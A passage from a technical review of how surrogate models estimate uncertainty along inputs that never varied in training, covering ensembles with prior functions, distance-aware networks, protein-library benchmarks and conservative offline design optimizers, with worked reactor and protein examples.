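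In a linear model with Gaussian noise, the method gives exact samples from the Bayesian posterior. For each sample, the engineer draws coefficients from the prior, adds random noise to the measured yields, and fits a correction to the coefficients with a penalty on its size. If the temperature column is always zero, only the penalty affects the correction to the temperature slope, so that correction is zero. Each sampled slope is therefore the one drawn from the prior, and the ensemble's standard deviation is τ per degree, as in the direct calculation.

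In a neural network, weight decay can still erase the trainable part's response to temperature, but it does not change the fixed part, so the ensemble keeps its uncertainty even if the engineer trains it for longer. But the engineer must choose the size of the prior function, which Osband and colleagues treat as a setting to tune.

Osband and colleagues tested the method on agents that learn by trial and error. In one task, an agent makes up to 60 left-or-right moves and receives a reward only if it moves right every time, while each move right deducts a little from its total. An ordinary bootstrap ensemble failed on the longer versions, because a network that has seen no rewards may predict zero everywhere. With prior functions, some members predicted a reward in untried states, so the agent kept exploring and found the reward. They also tried a penalty that pulls each network's weights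 towards their random starting values. In linear models this also gives exact posterior samples, but in these networks it helped little or not at all.

Osband and other colleagues later reported in *The Neural Testbed* (2021), a benchmark of uncertainty estimates, that prior functions were crucial for improving on ordinary ensembles' joint predictions of several outcomes. But in that benchmark the prior functions came from the same process that generated the data, so the ensemble had the correct prior. The reactor's engineer has no such process to draw from. An optimizer working from a fixed log also cannot test its optimistic guesses, as the agents in the 2018 experiments could.

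*Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks*, by Ciosek and colleagues (2020), trains a network to reproduce the outputs of a fixed random network on the training inputs. The trained network's remaining error at a new input serves as the uncertainty there, so this uncertainty does not depend on the yields.

In a linear version, suppose the random function's temperature slope has mean zero and variance τ², and the learner's slope starts at zero. The learner's slope stays at zero because temperature never varied in the training data. At t degrees above 80 °C, the average squared error is therefore τ²t², which equals the variance that Bayesian regression gives.

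Ciosek and colleagues prove that their uncertainty estimates never fall below the posterior uncertainty of a hypothetical Bayesian algorithm, and that they converge to zero as data accumulate. The first guarantee depends on that algorithm's prior. If the prior gives temperature a negligible effect, an estimate can be negligible and still be no lower than the posterior uncertainty. The second guarantee depends on which data are collected, since in the linear version further runs at 80 °C never reduce the error at 90 °C.

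Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, train a network to be uncertain away from the training data. They add noise to the training inputs and train the model to give a wide distribution of outputs for the noisy versions. An engineer who applied this to temperature would create the same artificial runs at 79 °C and 82 °C as before, but would train the model to give a wide distribution for them instead of the yields from 80 °C. The error bar would be wide where the other procedure made it narrow, but in both cases its width would come from the targets the engineer chose.

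### Features that leave out an input

Engineers who want a cheaper uncertainty estimate can train one network and apply Bayesian linear regression to its last hidden layer. Thakur, Lorsung and colleagues (2020), in *Learned Uncertainty-Aware (LUNA) Bases for Bayesian Regression using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks*, call this a neural linear model. If φ(x) is the vector of features in that layer and V is the posterior covariance of the output weights, the epistemic variance is

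φ(x)ᵀ V φ(x)

Temperature can affect this variance only through the features. If weight decay has removed temperature from the first layer, the features no longer depend on it, which is a form of feature collapse. The error bar is then the same at 90 °C as at 80 °C, whatever prior the engineer puts on the last layer.

Leftover weights can cause a subtler problem if the network has few features. Suppose it has only one, equal to the flow rate plus half the temperature change, where the half is left over from the starting weights. Heating by 2 units at 5 litres a minute gives the same feature value as 6 litres a minute at 80 °C. The surrogate therefore predicts the well-measured yield of the faster flow, with the same small error bar. A network with many features can usually distinguish the two settings if some of them respond to temperature.

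Thakur and colleagues found that ordinary training favours features that can't express uncertainty away from the data. To express it, the features must be able to combine into functions that agree on the data but differ elsewhere. Larger weights make this possible but don't improve the fit, so a penalty on large weights tends to shrink them. Training the features by maximizing the marginal likelihood doesn't solve the problem either.

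Held-out data may not reveal this loss of uncertainty. Thakur and colleagues fitted a model to a cubic curve, leaving a gap in the training data. Without a penalty, the model was uncertain in the gap and had an average test log-likelihood of −2.587. With a strong penalty, its uncertainty in the gap nearly disappeared. Its test log-likelihood still improved slightly, to −2.581, so an engineer choosing the penalty by this score would have picked the overconfident model.

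Their remedy, LUNA, trains several regressions on the same features to fit the data, with a penalty when their input gradients point in similar directions. It then discards these regressions and applies Bayesian regression to the features. On five real datasets with artificial gaps, LUNA had higher uncertainty inside the gaps without a large loss of predictive accuracy.

These experiments concern missing regions, but the gradient penalty also has a clear effect when an input is constant. Two regressions that fit the reactor log must have about the same flow slope, s. Their gradients can still be perpendicular if one has a temperature slope of s and the other has a temperature slope of −s. The features then have to respond to temperature, so the last layer can be uncertain about it. But the flow slope and the units of the two inputs determine the strength of this response, and neither contains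 information about the effect of temperature.

### Distance-aware networks

Some researchers instead restrict the features so that different inputs can't become too similar. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) note in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* that a model trained only on familiar inputs can never learn the correct distribution of labels for unfamiliar ones, even from unlimited data. If those labels could be anything, the best worst-case strategy under common scoring rules is to give every class equal probability outside the training domain. To do this, the model needs a measure of how far an input is from its training data.

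Their method, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance in feature space. It also aims to make distances between features reflect distances between inputs. If h(x) is the feature vector of x, the condition is

L₁ × d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ × d(x, x′)

where L₁ and L₂ are positive constants and d is a suitable measure of distance between inputs. The lower limit prevents feature collapse, and the upper limit stops the features from overreacting to meaningless changes.

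SNGP pursues this in networks built from residual blocks, which add a learned function to their input and pass on the sum, x + g(x). If no g can change its output by more than α times the change in its input, with α below 1, a block can't cancel its own input. For a chain of B blocks, the constants are

L₁ = (1 − α)^B and L₂ = (1 + α)^B

To limit α, the method rescales each weight matrix whenever its largest stretching factor exceeds a value c that the engineer sets.

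For ten blocks with α = 0.1, an input change of 1 moves the features by between 0.35 and 2.6. With α = 0.5, it moves them by between 0.001 and 58. If the Gaussian process has a signal variance of 1 and one precise measurement near the candidate, its standard deviation at feature distance D is √(1 − exp(−D²)). For the same input change, this is at least 0.34 with α = 0.1 but could be as low as 0.001 with α = 0.5. The original paper, *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), notes that a bound below 1 is sufficient for the condition but not necessary, so a looser network may still preserve distances, but this isn't guaranteed.

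Liu and colleagues report that SNGP outperformed other single-network methods at detecting unfamiliar inputs on image and language benchmarks. They also recommend combining it with ensembles, because an ensemble is overconfident far from the data if all its members are.

For an input that never varied in training, the method replaces an accidental error bar with a more deliberate one. In the simplest case, the learned functions g ignore temperature and the blocks pass it on unchanged, so the distance between the features at 80 °C and 90 °C equals the distance between the inputs. The standard deviation at 90 °C is then 0.80 if one unit is 10 °C, and 0.10 if one unit is 100 °C. The engineer's choice of unit in effect sets the lengthscale, as in an ordinary Gaussian process.

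The guarantee also assumes that the features have as many dimensions as the inputs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that practical networks often reduce the number of dimensions, which makes it impossible to preserve distances exactly. They also acknowledge that too strict a bound restricts what the network can learn. If an ordinary layer comes before the residual blocks, weight decay can remove temperature in that layer, and the later blocks can't restore it.

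Liu and colleagues choose c using validation data and recommend estimating the Gaussian process's overall variance from a small held-out set of familiar examples. For the reactor, all of those examples would come from 80 °C. A value of c that predicts yields well at that temperature may still allow features that differ little between 80 °C and 90 °C.

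## Protein libraries with positions that were never mutated

Protein engineers often work with data in which most directions never varied. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, and engineers replace some of them to improve a property such as heat resistance. They start from a natural sequence, called the *wild type*, and make a library of variants. Then they measure each variant and fit a surrogate to the results. Many libraries vary only a few positions in the chain. For example, *Kermut* (Groth, Kerrn and colleagues, 2024) tests a model on measurements of GB1, a binding protein of 56 amino acids. The dataset has 149,361 variants, which cover about 93% of all possible combinations at four positions. The other 52 positions are identical in every variant.

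### Constant columns in a one-hot encoding

To turn sequences into numbers, engineers often use a *one-hot encoding*, which has one column for each amino acid at each position. The column is 1 if the sequence has that amino acid there and 0 otherwise. To keep the table small, suppose that a protein has three positions and that only three amino acids exist, A, L and K. The wild type is ALK, and the laboratory mutates only the first two positions:

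| Sequence | 1A | 1L | 1K | 2A | 2L | 2K | 3A | 3L | 3K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALK | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| LLK | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| KLK | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AAK | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AKK | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rank check finds five never-varied directions among these nine columns. Three are harmless because the columns for each position add up to 1 in every possible sequence, so an optimizer can't move in these directions. The other two correspond to replacing the K at position 3 with A or L.

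Suppose the engineer centres the columns and gives every weight an independent prior with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. In the model, the effect of changing K to A at position 3 is the weight of 3A minus the weight of 3K. Both weights keep their priors after training on the library, so the effect has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.41τ. The effect of changing K to L has the same mean and standard deviation, even if one change is harmless and the other destroys the protein. For GB1, all 988 single substitutions at the 52 constant positions have this same mean and standard deviation.

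A Gaussian process can have the same problem. Groth and colleagues considered a kernel that depends only on the number of positions at which two sequences differ. In a library of single mutants, a variant at a new position differs from every training variant at exactly two positions. The model therefore gives all such variants the same prediction and the same error bar.

### Predicting mutations at held-out positions

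To measure how well models predict mutations at new positions, researchers take datasets in which the laboratory mutated almost every position and hide some of them during training. ProteinGym is a large collection of such datasets. Notin, Weitzman and colleagues (2023), in *ProteinNPT*, devised three ways of dividing each one into five parts, with a model training on four and predicting the fifth:

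- The *random* split assigns each variant to a part at random.
- The *modulo* split puts every fifth position in the same part.
- The *contiguous* split cuts the chain into five segments.

In the modulo and contiguous splits, the test positions never vary in the training data. Groth and colleagues report the following Spearman rank correlations across 217 datasets. A score of 1 means the model ranks the variants correctly, and a score near 0 means its ranking is unrelated to the correct one.

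| Model | Contiguous | Modulo | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot encoding only | 0.064 | 0.027 | 0.579 |
| One-hot plus a language model's score (ESM-1v) | 0.367 | 0.368 | 0.514 |
| One-hot plus another evolutionary score (TranceptEVE) | 0.441 | 0.440 | 0.550 |
| Language model's internal features (ESM-1v) | 0.481 | 0.506 | 0.639 |
| ProteinNPT | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.730 |
| Kermut | 0.610 | 0.633 | 0.744 |

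ProteinGym later corrected its modulo and contiguous splits, and Kermut's scores on them fell slightly, to 0.631 and 0.591.

The one-hot model does almost no better than chance at new positions, as the algebra predicts. Its scores are probably not exactly zero because the benchmark computes one correlation over all five parts, and the model's constant prediction can differ from part to part.

Its score of 0.579 on the random split is possible because the training data contain other substitutions at the same positions. These datasets contain single mutants, so the column for a test variant's new amino acid is zero throughout the training data. But the other substitutions at that position set the wild-type column to zero, so the model can learn how sensitive the position is, which it couldn't do if the position never varied. If changing K to A at position 3 lowers the measurement by 2, a regression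 with equal priors gives K a weight of 1 and A a weight of −1, so it predicts a loss of 1 from changing K to L. If the training data include all 18 substitutions other than K to L, and they lower the measurement by 2 on average, the predicted loss is 1.9.

Other studies have found a large gap between the splits. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) found that one-hot encodings gave rank correlations near zero on contiguous and modulo splits, although they often outperformed language-model features on random splits. In *A systematic analysis of regression models for protein engineering*, Michael, Kæstel-Hansen and colleagues (2024) held out blocks of 15 positions in five proteins. Their models had no predictive ability at the held-out positions of one protein, a TIM barrel, although they had predicted its random held-out variants about as well as those of the other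 proteins. *Can Tabular In-Context Learners Generalize to Biomolecular Property Prediction?* (2026) reported a correlation of 0.767 on ProteinGym's random split, but found random splits substantially easier than contiguous or modulo splits.

All these figures measure accuracy only. They don't reveal whether a model's error bars are right at a position that never varied.

### Evidence from evolution and physics

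The models that do well at new positions use information from outside the library. A protein language model is a neural network trained on large collections of natural sequences, usually to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain. Position 3 may be constant in the laboratory's library but vary between related proteins in nature. This is the best objection to the thesis, because the prior for an unmutated position can summarize real observations of what happened when that position changed, rather than being an arbitrary setting like the unit of a temperature column.

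Kermut uses such a model to set the prior mean of a Gaussian process. For a single substitution, the evolutionary score is

score = log p(new amino acid) − log p(wild-type amino acid)

where p is the probability that the language model gives each amino acid at that position. The prior mean is α × score + β, and Kermut learns the numbers α and β from the library. Suppose that at position 3 the language model gives K a probability of 0.3, R a probability of 0.6 and W a probability of 0.001. Changing K to R then has a score of 0.69, and changing K to W has a score of −5.70. If α is 0.5, the prior mean rises by 0.35 for R and falls by 2.85 for W, whereas a one-hot regression would treat the two changes alike.

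The benchmark results show that this information is useful. One-hot columns can't rank variants at a new position, so nearly all of the correlations of 0.37 to 0.44 in the second and third rows of the table must come from the evolutionary scores.

Kermut also uses the protein's three-dimensional structure. Part of its kernel gives two mutations a high covariance if they occur in similar surroundings, a second network assigns the new amino acids similar probabilities, and the two positions are close together in space. When Groth and colleagues removed this part, the rank correlation fell by 0.082 on the contiguous split and 0.033 on the random one. Replacing the evolutionary prior mean with a constant reduced the correlation by 0.036 and 0.008, respectively. Both kinds of outside information therefore mattered more on the contiguous split, where the library had no direct evidence.

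A prior can also come from physics. In *Biophysics-based protein language models for protein engineering*, Gelman, Johnson and colleagues (2025) simulated about 20 million variants of each protein, with mutations at every position. They trained a network called METL-Local on the simulated properties and then on laboratory measurements. At positions that never varied in the measurements, METL-Local's average rank correlation across 11 datasets was 0.59, compared with 0.65 for ProteinNPT. This test also measured only accuracy.

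A surrogate's predictions and uncertainty at position 3 can therefore rest on real evidence from evolution or simulation, even though none comes from the library. That evidence may not apply to the property the engineer wants.

### Error bars at held-out positions

Groth and colleagues are among the few who tested uncertainty estimates on held-out positions, and their results partly support the opposing claim. Kermut predicted higher variance on average for the modulo and contiguous splits, where it was less accurate, than for the random split. Overall, its confidence intervals contained roughly the right share of the measurements.

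The error bars were less useful for judging individual predictions. Groth and colleagues sorted the predictions by their predicted uncertainty and compared it with the actual errors. The two matched best on the random split and poorly for an influenza protein, particularly on the two splits by position. The predicted uncertainties also varied little within each split. Kermut gave wider error bars to new positions as a group, but these often didn't separate accurate predictions from inaccurate ones. If every candidate at a new position has nearly the same error bar, a penalty for uncertainty hardly changes how an optimizer ranks them.

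Other models gave worse uncertainty estimates, so good predictions at new positions don't guarantee good error bars. ProteinNPT estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of the network during prediction, and its estimates were overconfident on all three splits. A Gaussian process that used only language-model features was generally poorly calibrated.

Michael and colleagues obtained more encouraging results for β-lactamase, an enzyme that breaks down antibiotics. Most of their models were well calibrated, and slightly better calibrated on held-out positions than on random variants. But most methods gave about the same uncertainty no matter how many mutations separated a variant from the wild type. Only a Gaussian process with a linear kernel gave higher uncertainty as the number of mutations increased.

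*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for protein engineering* (Greenman, Amini and Yang, 2025) compared seven methods of estimating uncertainty. Its harder tests held out variants with more mutations, or designed variants, instead of whole positions. On the hardest of these, most methods' uncertainty had almost no rank correlation with the error. Language-model features often improved predictions substantially when the test variants differed a lot from the training data, but their effect on the ranking of uncertainties had no clear relationship to that difference. In simulated design campaigns, methods that used uncertainty never did better than choosing the variants with the highest predictions.

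Kermut's good overall calibration also depends on how the benchmark hides positions. Kermut uses the positions in the training data to learn how quickly covariance falls with distance, and it applies the same rate to the hidden ones. As with a hierarchical prior, this is reasonable when a mechanical rule selects the hidden positions, but less so when a laboratory chose its four positions because they were close to a binding site.

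### When evolution selected for a different property

Michael and colleagues note that the function engineers optimize will often differ from the one evolution selected for. An engineer may want an enzyme to act on a new chemical, for example, or to survive in a detergent. Gelman and colleagues add that the selective pressures on each protein are largely unknown, and that shared ancestry and uneven sampling of species also affect the patterns in natural sequences.

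Kermut uses the same weight α for the evolutionary score at every position, which builds in the assumption that evolutionary evidence transfers between positions. If position 3 had its own weight, α₃, the library could not inform it. A variant's evolutionary score sums contributions from its mutated positions only, and position 3 is never mutated, so it contributes zero for every sequence in the library. Under an independent prior, α₃ therefore keeps its prior distribution, like the weight on a dead pixel. Replacing the one-hot columns with an evolutionary score still leaves a never-varied direction, but that direction now represents the relevance of evolution at position 3 rather than the effect of a substitution there.

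The two models can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose fitting the library data gives a shared α of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The predicted gain from changing K to R is then 0.35 ± 0.014. If α₃ instead has an independent prior with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, the predicted gain is 0.35 ± 0.35. With κ = 2 and no other uncertainty, a pessimistic optimizer makes the substitution under the first model but keeps the K under the second.

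A prior from evolution can make predictions worse in one kind of extrapolation even though it helps in another. Groth and colleagues trained Kermut on single mutants of GB1 and tested it on variants with more mutations. The rank correlation was −0.14 with the evolutionary prior mean and 0.37 with a constant mean. They suggest that evolutionary scores tend to become less accurate as mutations accumulate. The test involved the same four positions throughout, so it covers new combinations of mutations but not new positions.

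The benefit of the evolutionary mean also depends on the property being measured. Across the three ProteinGym splits, replacing this mean with a constant lowered Kermut's correlation by about 0.04 for binding and for organisms' growth or survival, but by only 0.003 for protein stability.

Gelman and colleagues found something similar with simulations. Their standard simulations of GB1 left out the antibody it binds. Adding the antibody improved predictions of binding from small training sets, with the largest gain at a position vital to binding. This supports the view that outside evidence helps most when it concerns the property being designed.

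Finding variants better than the wild type is harder still. When Gelman and colleagues trained models only on variants that scored below the wild type and tested them on variants that scored above it, the rank correlations were under 0.3 for most datasets. A physics-based score and an evolutionary score, which didn't use the measurements, also did worse here than in the other extrapolation tests. Gelman and colleagues suspect these scores mostly capture whether a protein works at all. A prior based on such a score can help an engineer avoid damaging mutations at a new position, but it may not identify beneficial ones.

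### Mutating the position

A few measurements at position 3 would test whether evolutionary evidence applies there. Suppose the effect of a substitution is α₃ times its score, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1. Measuring the variant with W, whose score is −5.70, reduces the standard deviation of α₃ from 0.5 to 0.17. Measuring the more promising variant with R reduces it only to 0.47, because its score is close to zero. The most informative variant may therefore be one the engineer expects to be useless as a product. Neither measurement alone would show whether effects at that position are proportional to the score.

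An engineer can also hold out positions that the library did vary. *Engineering selective amyloid precursor protein inhibitors by machine learning* describes a library with seven mutated positions. The researchers trained a model on six positions at a time and tested it on the seventh. They evaluated the predictions by correlation, so this test, too, measured only accuracy. The result extends to an eighth position only if that position resembles the other seven.

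Gelman and colleagues also trained METL-Local on 64 variants of green fluorescent protein, searched for sequences with the highest predicted brightness, and made those proteins. All ten designs that used only substitutions from the training set fluoresced. Among the designs that used only new substitutions, some possibly at new positions, four of the five with five mutations fluoresced, as did two of the five with ten mutations. None of the ten random variants made with new substitutions showed more than minimal fluorescence, so the simulations had provided useful information about mutations missing from the measurements.

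But the designs with new substitutions were all dimmer than the wild type, and a second fluorescent marker suggested that most were also less stable. The designs with familiar substitutions appeared more stable than the wild type, but none was brighter. Gelman and colleagues suggest that the simulations may have helped by favouring stability rather than directly favouring brightness.

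## Conservative optimizers for design from a fixed dataset

Gelman and colleagues could make their designed proteins and measure how brightly they fluoresced. Engineers who optimize offline can't run such tests, so researchers have proposed several safeguards for them. When a design has values not seen in training, each safeguard has to rely on something other than the training measurements.

### Lowering predictions where the search goes

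Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, train a surrogate to predict low values at the designs an optimizer is likely to reach. During training, they start from designs in the dataset and take 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current surrogate. They then minimize

α × (E_μ[f̂(x)] − E_D[f̂(x)]) + ½ E_D[(f̂(x) − y)²]

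Here f̂ is the surrogate, E_D averages over the dataset, E_μ averages over the end points of the ascents, and α is a positive weight. The loss is ordinary squared error plus a term, weighted by α, that lowers the predictions at the end points and raises them at the recorded designs.

A linear surrogate of the reactor shows what α does. With a step size of 0.05, fifty steps move each input by 2.5 times its slope. Suppose the flow rate has a variance of 1 in the log. The squared error pulls the flow slope towards its measured value s and the penalty pulls it towards zero, so it settles at s/(1 + 2.5α), wherever training started. The temperature slope doesn't affect the squared error, because every run was at 80 °C. Only the penalty acts on it, multiplying it by 1 − 2.5αλ at each training step, where λ is the learning rate. After 10,000 steps of plain gradient descent with λ = 0.001, the slopes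 are:

| α | Flow slope | Temperature slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98% of the measured slope | 78% of its starting value |
| 0.1 | 80% of the measured slope | 8% of its starting value |
| 1 | 29% of the measured slope | almost zero |

For temperature, the penalty works like weight decay. It flattens the surrogate's response to temperature but never makes the surrogate predict that heating will do harm. If the optimizer can choose temperature separately, this is enough to keep it at 80 °C, because changing the temperature would not improve the predicted outcome.

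The result is less reassuring when the inputs are linked. Suppose again that heating to 90 °C lowers the yield by 2 but permits a faster flow that raises it by 1. If the ascents during training change flow and temperature separately, the temperature slope ends near zero and the flow slope stays positive for every α. The surrogate then predicts a gain from heating the reactor and running it faster, but the yield falls by 1. If the training ascents must raise both inputs together, the penalty acts on their combined effect and lowers the temperature slope until it cancels the gain from flow, so the optimizer stays at 80 °C. With the same log, the estimated effect of heating is 0 in the first case and −1 in the second, while the true effect is −2.

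Trabucco and colleagues set a limit τ on the difference E_μ[f̂(x)] − E_D[f̂(x)], and training adjusts α to meet it. They chose τ by hand, using 0.5 for continuous tasks and 2.0 for discrete ones. If only temperature can change, the predicted gain from fifty steps is 2.5 times the square of the temperature slope, so every slope between about −0.45 and 0.45 meets the limit of 0.5. All of these slopes fit the log equally well.

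Trabucco and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the surrogate's average prediction for the designs its search finds is no higher than their true average value. The proof assumes a limit on the true function's steepness and a surrogate that can be steeper. The required α therefore depends on how steep the true function is, which can't be estimated for temperature from the log. The guarantee also applies only to the average, so individual designs can still be overrated.

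The method's normalized score averaged 0.985 across seven benchmark tasks. The next best method, gradient ascent on the mean prediction of an ensemble, averaged 0.852, and a pessimistic version that used the ensemble's lowest prediction averaged 0.829. The score on each task is the best true value among 128 proposed designs, so a method can score well even if most of its designs are poor. The scores also don't separate designs that changed an input that was constant in the dataset from designs that kept it the same.

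### Keeping designs near the training examples

An engineer can prevent the optimizer from going far from the data without altering the surrogate. Lipaei, Ghaemi and Sabzikari (2025) did this in *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design*, using a surrogate trained on simulated glider wings. Their database of 150,000 simulations varied eight inputs, including span, taper, twist and speed. They computed four more features from these inputs, standardized all twelve, and measured each candidate's average distance to its 20 nearest training points. The optimizer had to reject any candidate whose average distance exceeded 1.381, a limit that 95% of a held-out set met.

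The surrogate was an ensemble of five networks. Its original 95% intervals contained all 14 outputs used in the optimization for only 17.5% of ordinary test cases. Lipaei and colleagues widened the intervals using errors on held-back simulations, which raised this figure to 94.7%. But the widened intervals contained all 14 outputs for only 73.8% of the test cases picked from the edges and extremes of the database, so it was sensible to add a limit on distance.

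Of 16,384 candidate wings, 13,418 met the distance limit at all three flight speeds, and 2,998 met every requirement. Lipaei and colleagues fixed 20 of these designs and all their intervals before running 60 new simulations, one for each wing at each speed. All 14 outputs fell inside their intervals in 58 of the 60 simulations, and all 60 met the hard requirements. This is good evidence for the opposing claim, because an optimizer had selected the designs and nobody could adjust the intervals afterwards.

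The evidence covers only the inputs that varied. Every simulation used the same wing cross-section, altitude, fuselage and tail, and none of these is among the twelve features. A wing with a different cross-section would get the same distance score as the original, however badly it flew. The 60 new simulations tested new combinations of span, taper and the other varied inputs, so they couldn't show whether the score misses a bad cross-section.

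Adding altitude to the features would raise the problem of units again, because a constant column can't be standardized. Suppose that a wing's 20 nearest neighbours are all at a distance of 1.2. The limit allows the altitude to change by up to 684 metres if the engineer counts 1,000 metres as one unit, but by only 68 metres if one unit is 100 metres. More simulations at the original altitude can loosen the restriction. If they bring the neighbours to a distance of 0.5 and the limit stays the same, the permitted change grows from 684 to 1,287 metres.

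The engineer can avoid choosing a unit by forbidding all movement in the directions that the rank check finds. For a recorded input, this is the most dependable safeguard, because the decision to stay at 80 °C doesn't depend on a prior, kernel or penalty. But it rules out every other temperature, including any that would be better. If the best yield is 3 at 80 °C and 5 at 90 °C, the engineer gives up 2 and cannot estimate that loss from the log.

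Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, analyse this problem more generally by deriving an upper bound on how often a surrogate ranks a near-optimal design below a clearly worse one. The bound is the sum of the ranking error on the training data, terms for the model's complexity and the limited sample, and a term for the mismatch between the training data and the near-optimal designs. If the best designs are at 90 °C, more runs at 80 °C reduce the sampling error but not the mismatch. Lyu and colleagues conclude that when near-optimal designs are far enough from the data, no offline method can avoid over-optimistic extrapolation. An optimizer confined to 80 °C avoids extrapolating in temperature but can't find the best designs at 90 °C.

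### Swapping one uncertainty estimate for another

Other methods let the search leave the data and use the surrogate's uncertainty to decide which designs to trust. Rimon, Janmohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Aware Quality-Diversity Optimization For Offline Biological Sequence Design*, apply this idea to RNA, DNA and protein sequences. Their method, POME, searches for a varied set of good sequences and gives each sequence x the score

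log p(x) + log P(y ≥ y* | x)

The probability p(x) comes from a model pretrained on large collections of biological sequences, and is higher for sequences that resemble natural ones. The other term is the logarithm of the probability that the property y reaches a target y*. Rimon and colleagues set y* three quarters of the way from the lowest to the highest value in the dataset. They calculate the probability of reaching it from the mean and standard deviation of the predictions of an ensemble of ten networks, assuming a Gaussian distribution.

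This score penalizes uncertainty only when the predicted value is above the target. If the prediction is 0.5 above the target, raising the standard deviation from 0.2 to 1 lowers the probability of success from 99% to 69%. If the prediction is 0.5 below, the same increase raises the probability from 0.6% to 31%. An overly wide error bar can therefore lead the search to an untried sequence, whereas under a lower confidence bound it would always reduce the sequence's score.

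To check whether POME depends on the ensemble, Rimon and colleagues replaced it with a Gaussian process. The best score in the final set of 128 sequences hardly changed:

| Task | Best, ensemble | Best, Gaussian process | Average, ensemble | Average, Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNA, ribosome load | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| DNA, binding strength | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Green fluorescent protein | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.67 |

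The swap shows that POME can work with either estimate on these tasks. But at a position that never varied in the training data, the swap would replace an error bar that depends on starting weights with one that depends on a kernel, so agreement between the two wouldn't show that either was right.

Much of POME's success seems to come from the pretrained model. With the surrogate removed, the best scores were still 1.00, 0.86 and 0.91. Rimon and colleagues also compared POME with an earlier method that maximizes a lower confidence bound, using an ensemble of Trabucco and colleagues' conservative models. The earlier method's best scores were lower on all three tasks, at 0.86, 0.78 and 0.70. Rimon and colleagues conclude that accounting for uncertainty is not enough without prior knowledge of which sequences are plausible. Like Kermut's evolutionary scores, that knowledge is evidence from outside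 the dataset, although it doesn't concern the property the engineer wants.

For the fluorescent protein, they also kept every design within ten substitutions of the wild type, because the dataset consists almost entirely of such variants. This restriction provided part of the protection on that task. The scores for the RNA and protein tasks came from networks trained on larger datasets, not from laboratory measurements of the new designs.

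### Weighted conformal intervals

Conformal prediction is another way to set the multiplier κ from held-back data, called *calibration* data. For each calibration run, the engineer subtracts the measured yield from the surrogate's prediction and divides the difference by the surrogate's predicted standard deviation. If 90% of these values are at most 1.8, the lower bound for a new design is μ(x) − 1.8σ(x), apart from a small correction for the size of the calibration set.

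This bound holds for 90% of new designs if they come from the same distribution as the calibration data. An optimizer's designs don't. *Weighted* conformal prediction corrects for the difference by giving each calibration run the weight

w(x) = (density of proposed designs at x) / (density of recorded designs at x)

If the operators mostly ran the reactor slowly and the optimizer prefers fast flows, the few fast runs in the log get larger weights. But the log has no runs at 90 °C to reweight. The density of recorded designs there is zero, so the ratio is undefined.

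*Conformal Candidate Certification for Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Choi, 2026) uses weighted conformal prediction to decide which of an optimizer's designs are worth testing. Its theorem requires the density ratio used to compute the weights to exist and be bounded above. Each candidate also receives a weight. If its share of the total weight exceeds the permitted error rate, the lower bound becomes minus infinity and the method doesn't certify the design, which is a sensible precaution for candidates that the data can't support.

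With the true ratio, this precaution would reject every design at 90 °C. But the engineer has to estimate the weights, and Choi's main method makes them proportional to exp(f̂(x)/T), where f̂(x) is the surrogate's prediction and T is a positive constant. This exponential is finite at any design temperature.

Suppose the surrogate predicts the same yield for every calibration run and 1 more for a candidate at 90 °C. With T = 0.35, the candidate has 17.4 times the weight of a single run. With 99 calibration runs, its share of the total weight is 15%, which exceeds the permitted error rate of 10%, so the method does not certify it. With 999 runs, its share falls to 1.7% and the lower bound becomes finite. The additional runs were all at 80 °C, yet they allow the method to certify a design at 90 °C. The bound there is μ(90) minus a multiple of σ(90), and neither was compared with a yield at 90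 °C.

Choi tested the method on a synthetic problem with one input. At a nominal coverage of 90%, the weighted bounds were correct for 99.0% of the candidates and the unweighted bounds for 41.6%. The weighted method certified 16.7% of the candidates, with a false-acceptance rate below 0.5%. Accepting every design predicted to exceed the target would have meant accepting all the candidates, but only 41% met the target.

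The comparison shows how badly ordinary conformal prediction can fail when an optimizer chooses the designs. It is weaker evidence that weighting solves the problem outside the data. The training inputs lay between −1.5 and 1.5 and the candidates between 1.55 and 3.0, so they lacked the overlap the theorem requires. Choi also wrote the surrogate's mean and standard deviation as formulas instead of fitting them. The standard deviation grows for inputs above 1.5 and has an extra peak at 2.60, close to 2.58, where the surrogate overestimates most, but an engineer with only the reactor log wouldn't know where to put such a peak.

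### Optimization from samples

A dataset may not contain enough information to find a good design even if every input varied. Balkanski and Singer showed this for convex functions, and Qian and colleagues present similar proofs for other problems, both using a polynomial number of random samples.

The *maximum coverage* problem is to choose a limited number of sets that together contain as many elements as possible. With queries, a simple greedy algorithm always reaches at least 63% of the optimum. From samples alone, the best fraction that any algorithm can guarantee shrinks towards zero as the problem grows, whatever distribution the samples come from. The result for convex functions still holds if the functions are strongly convex and have limited steepness.

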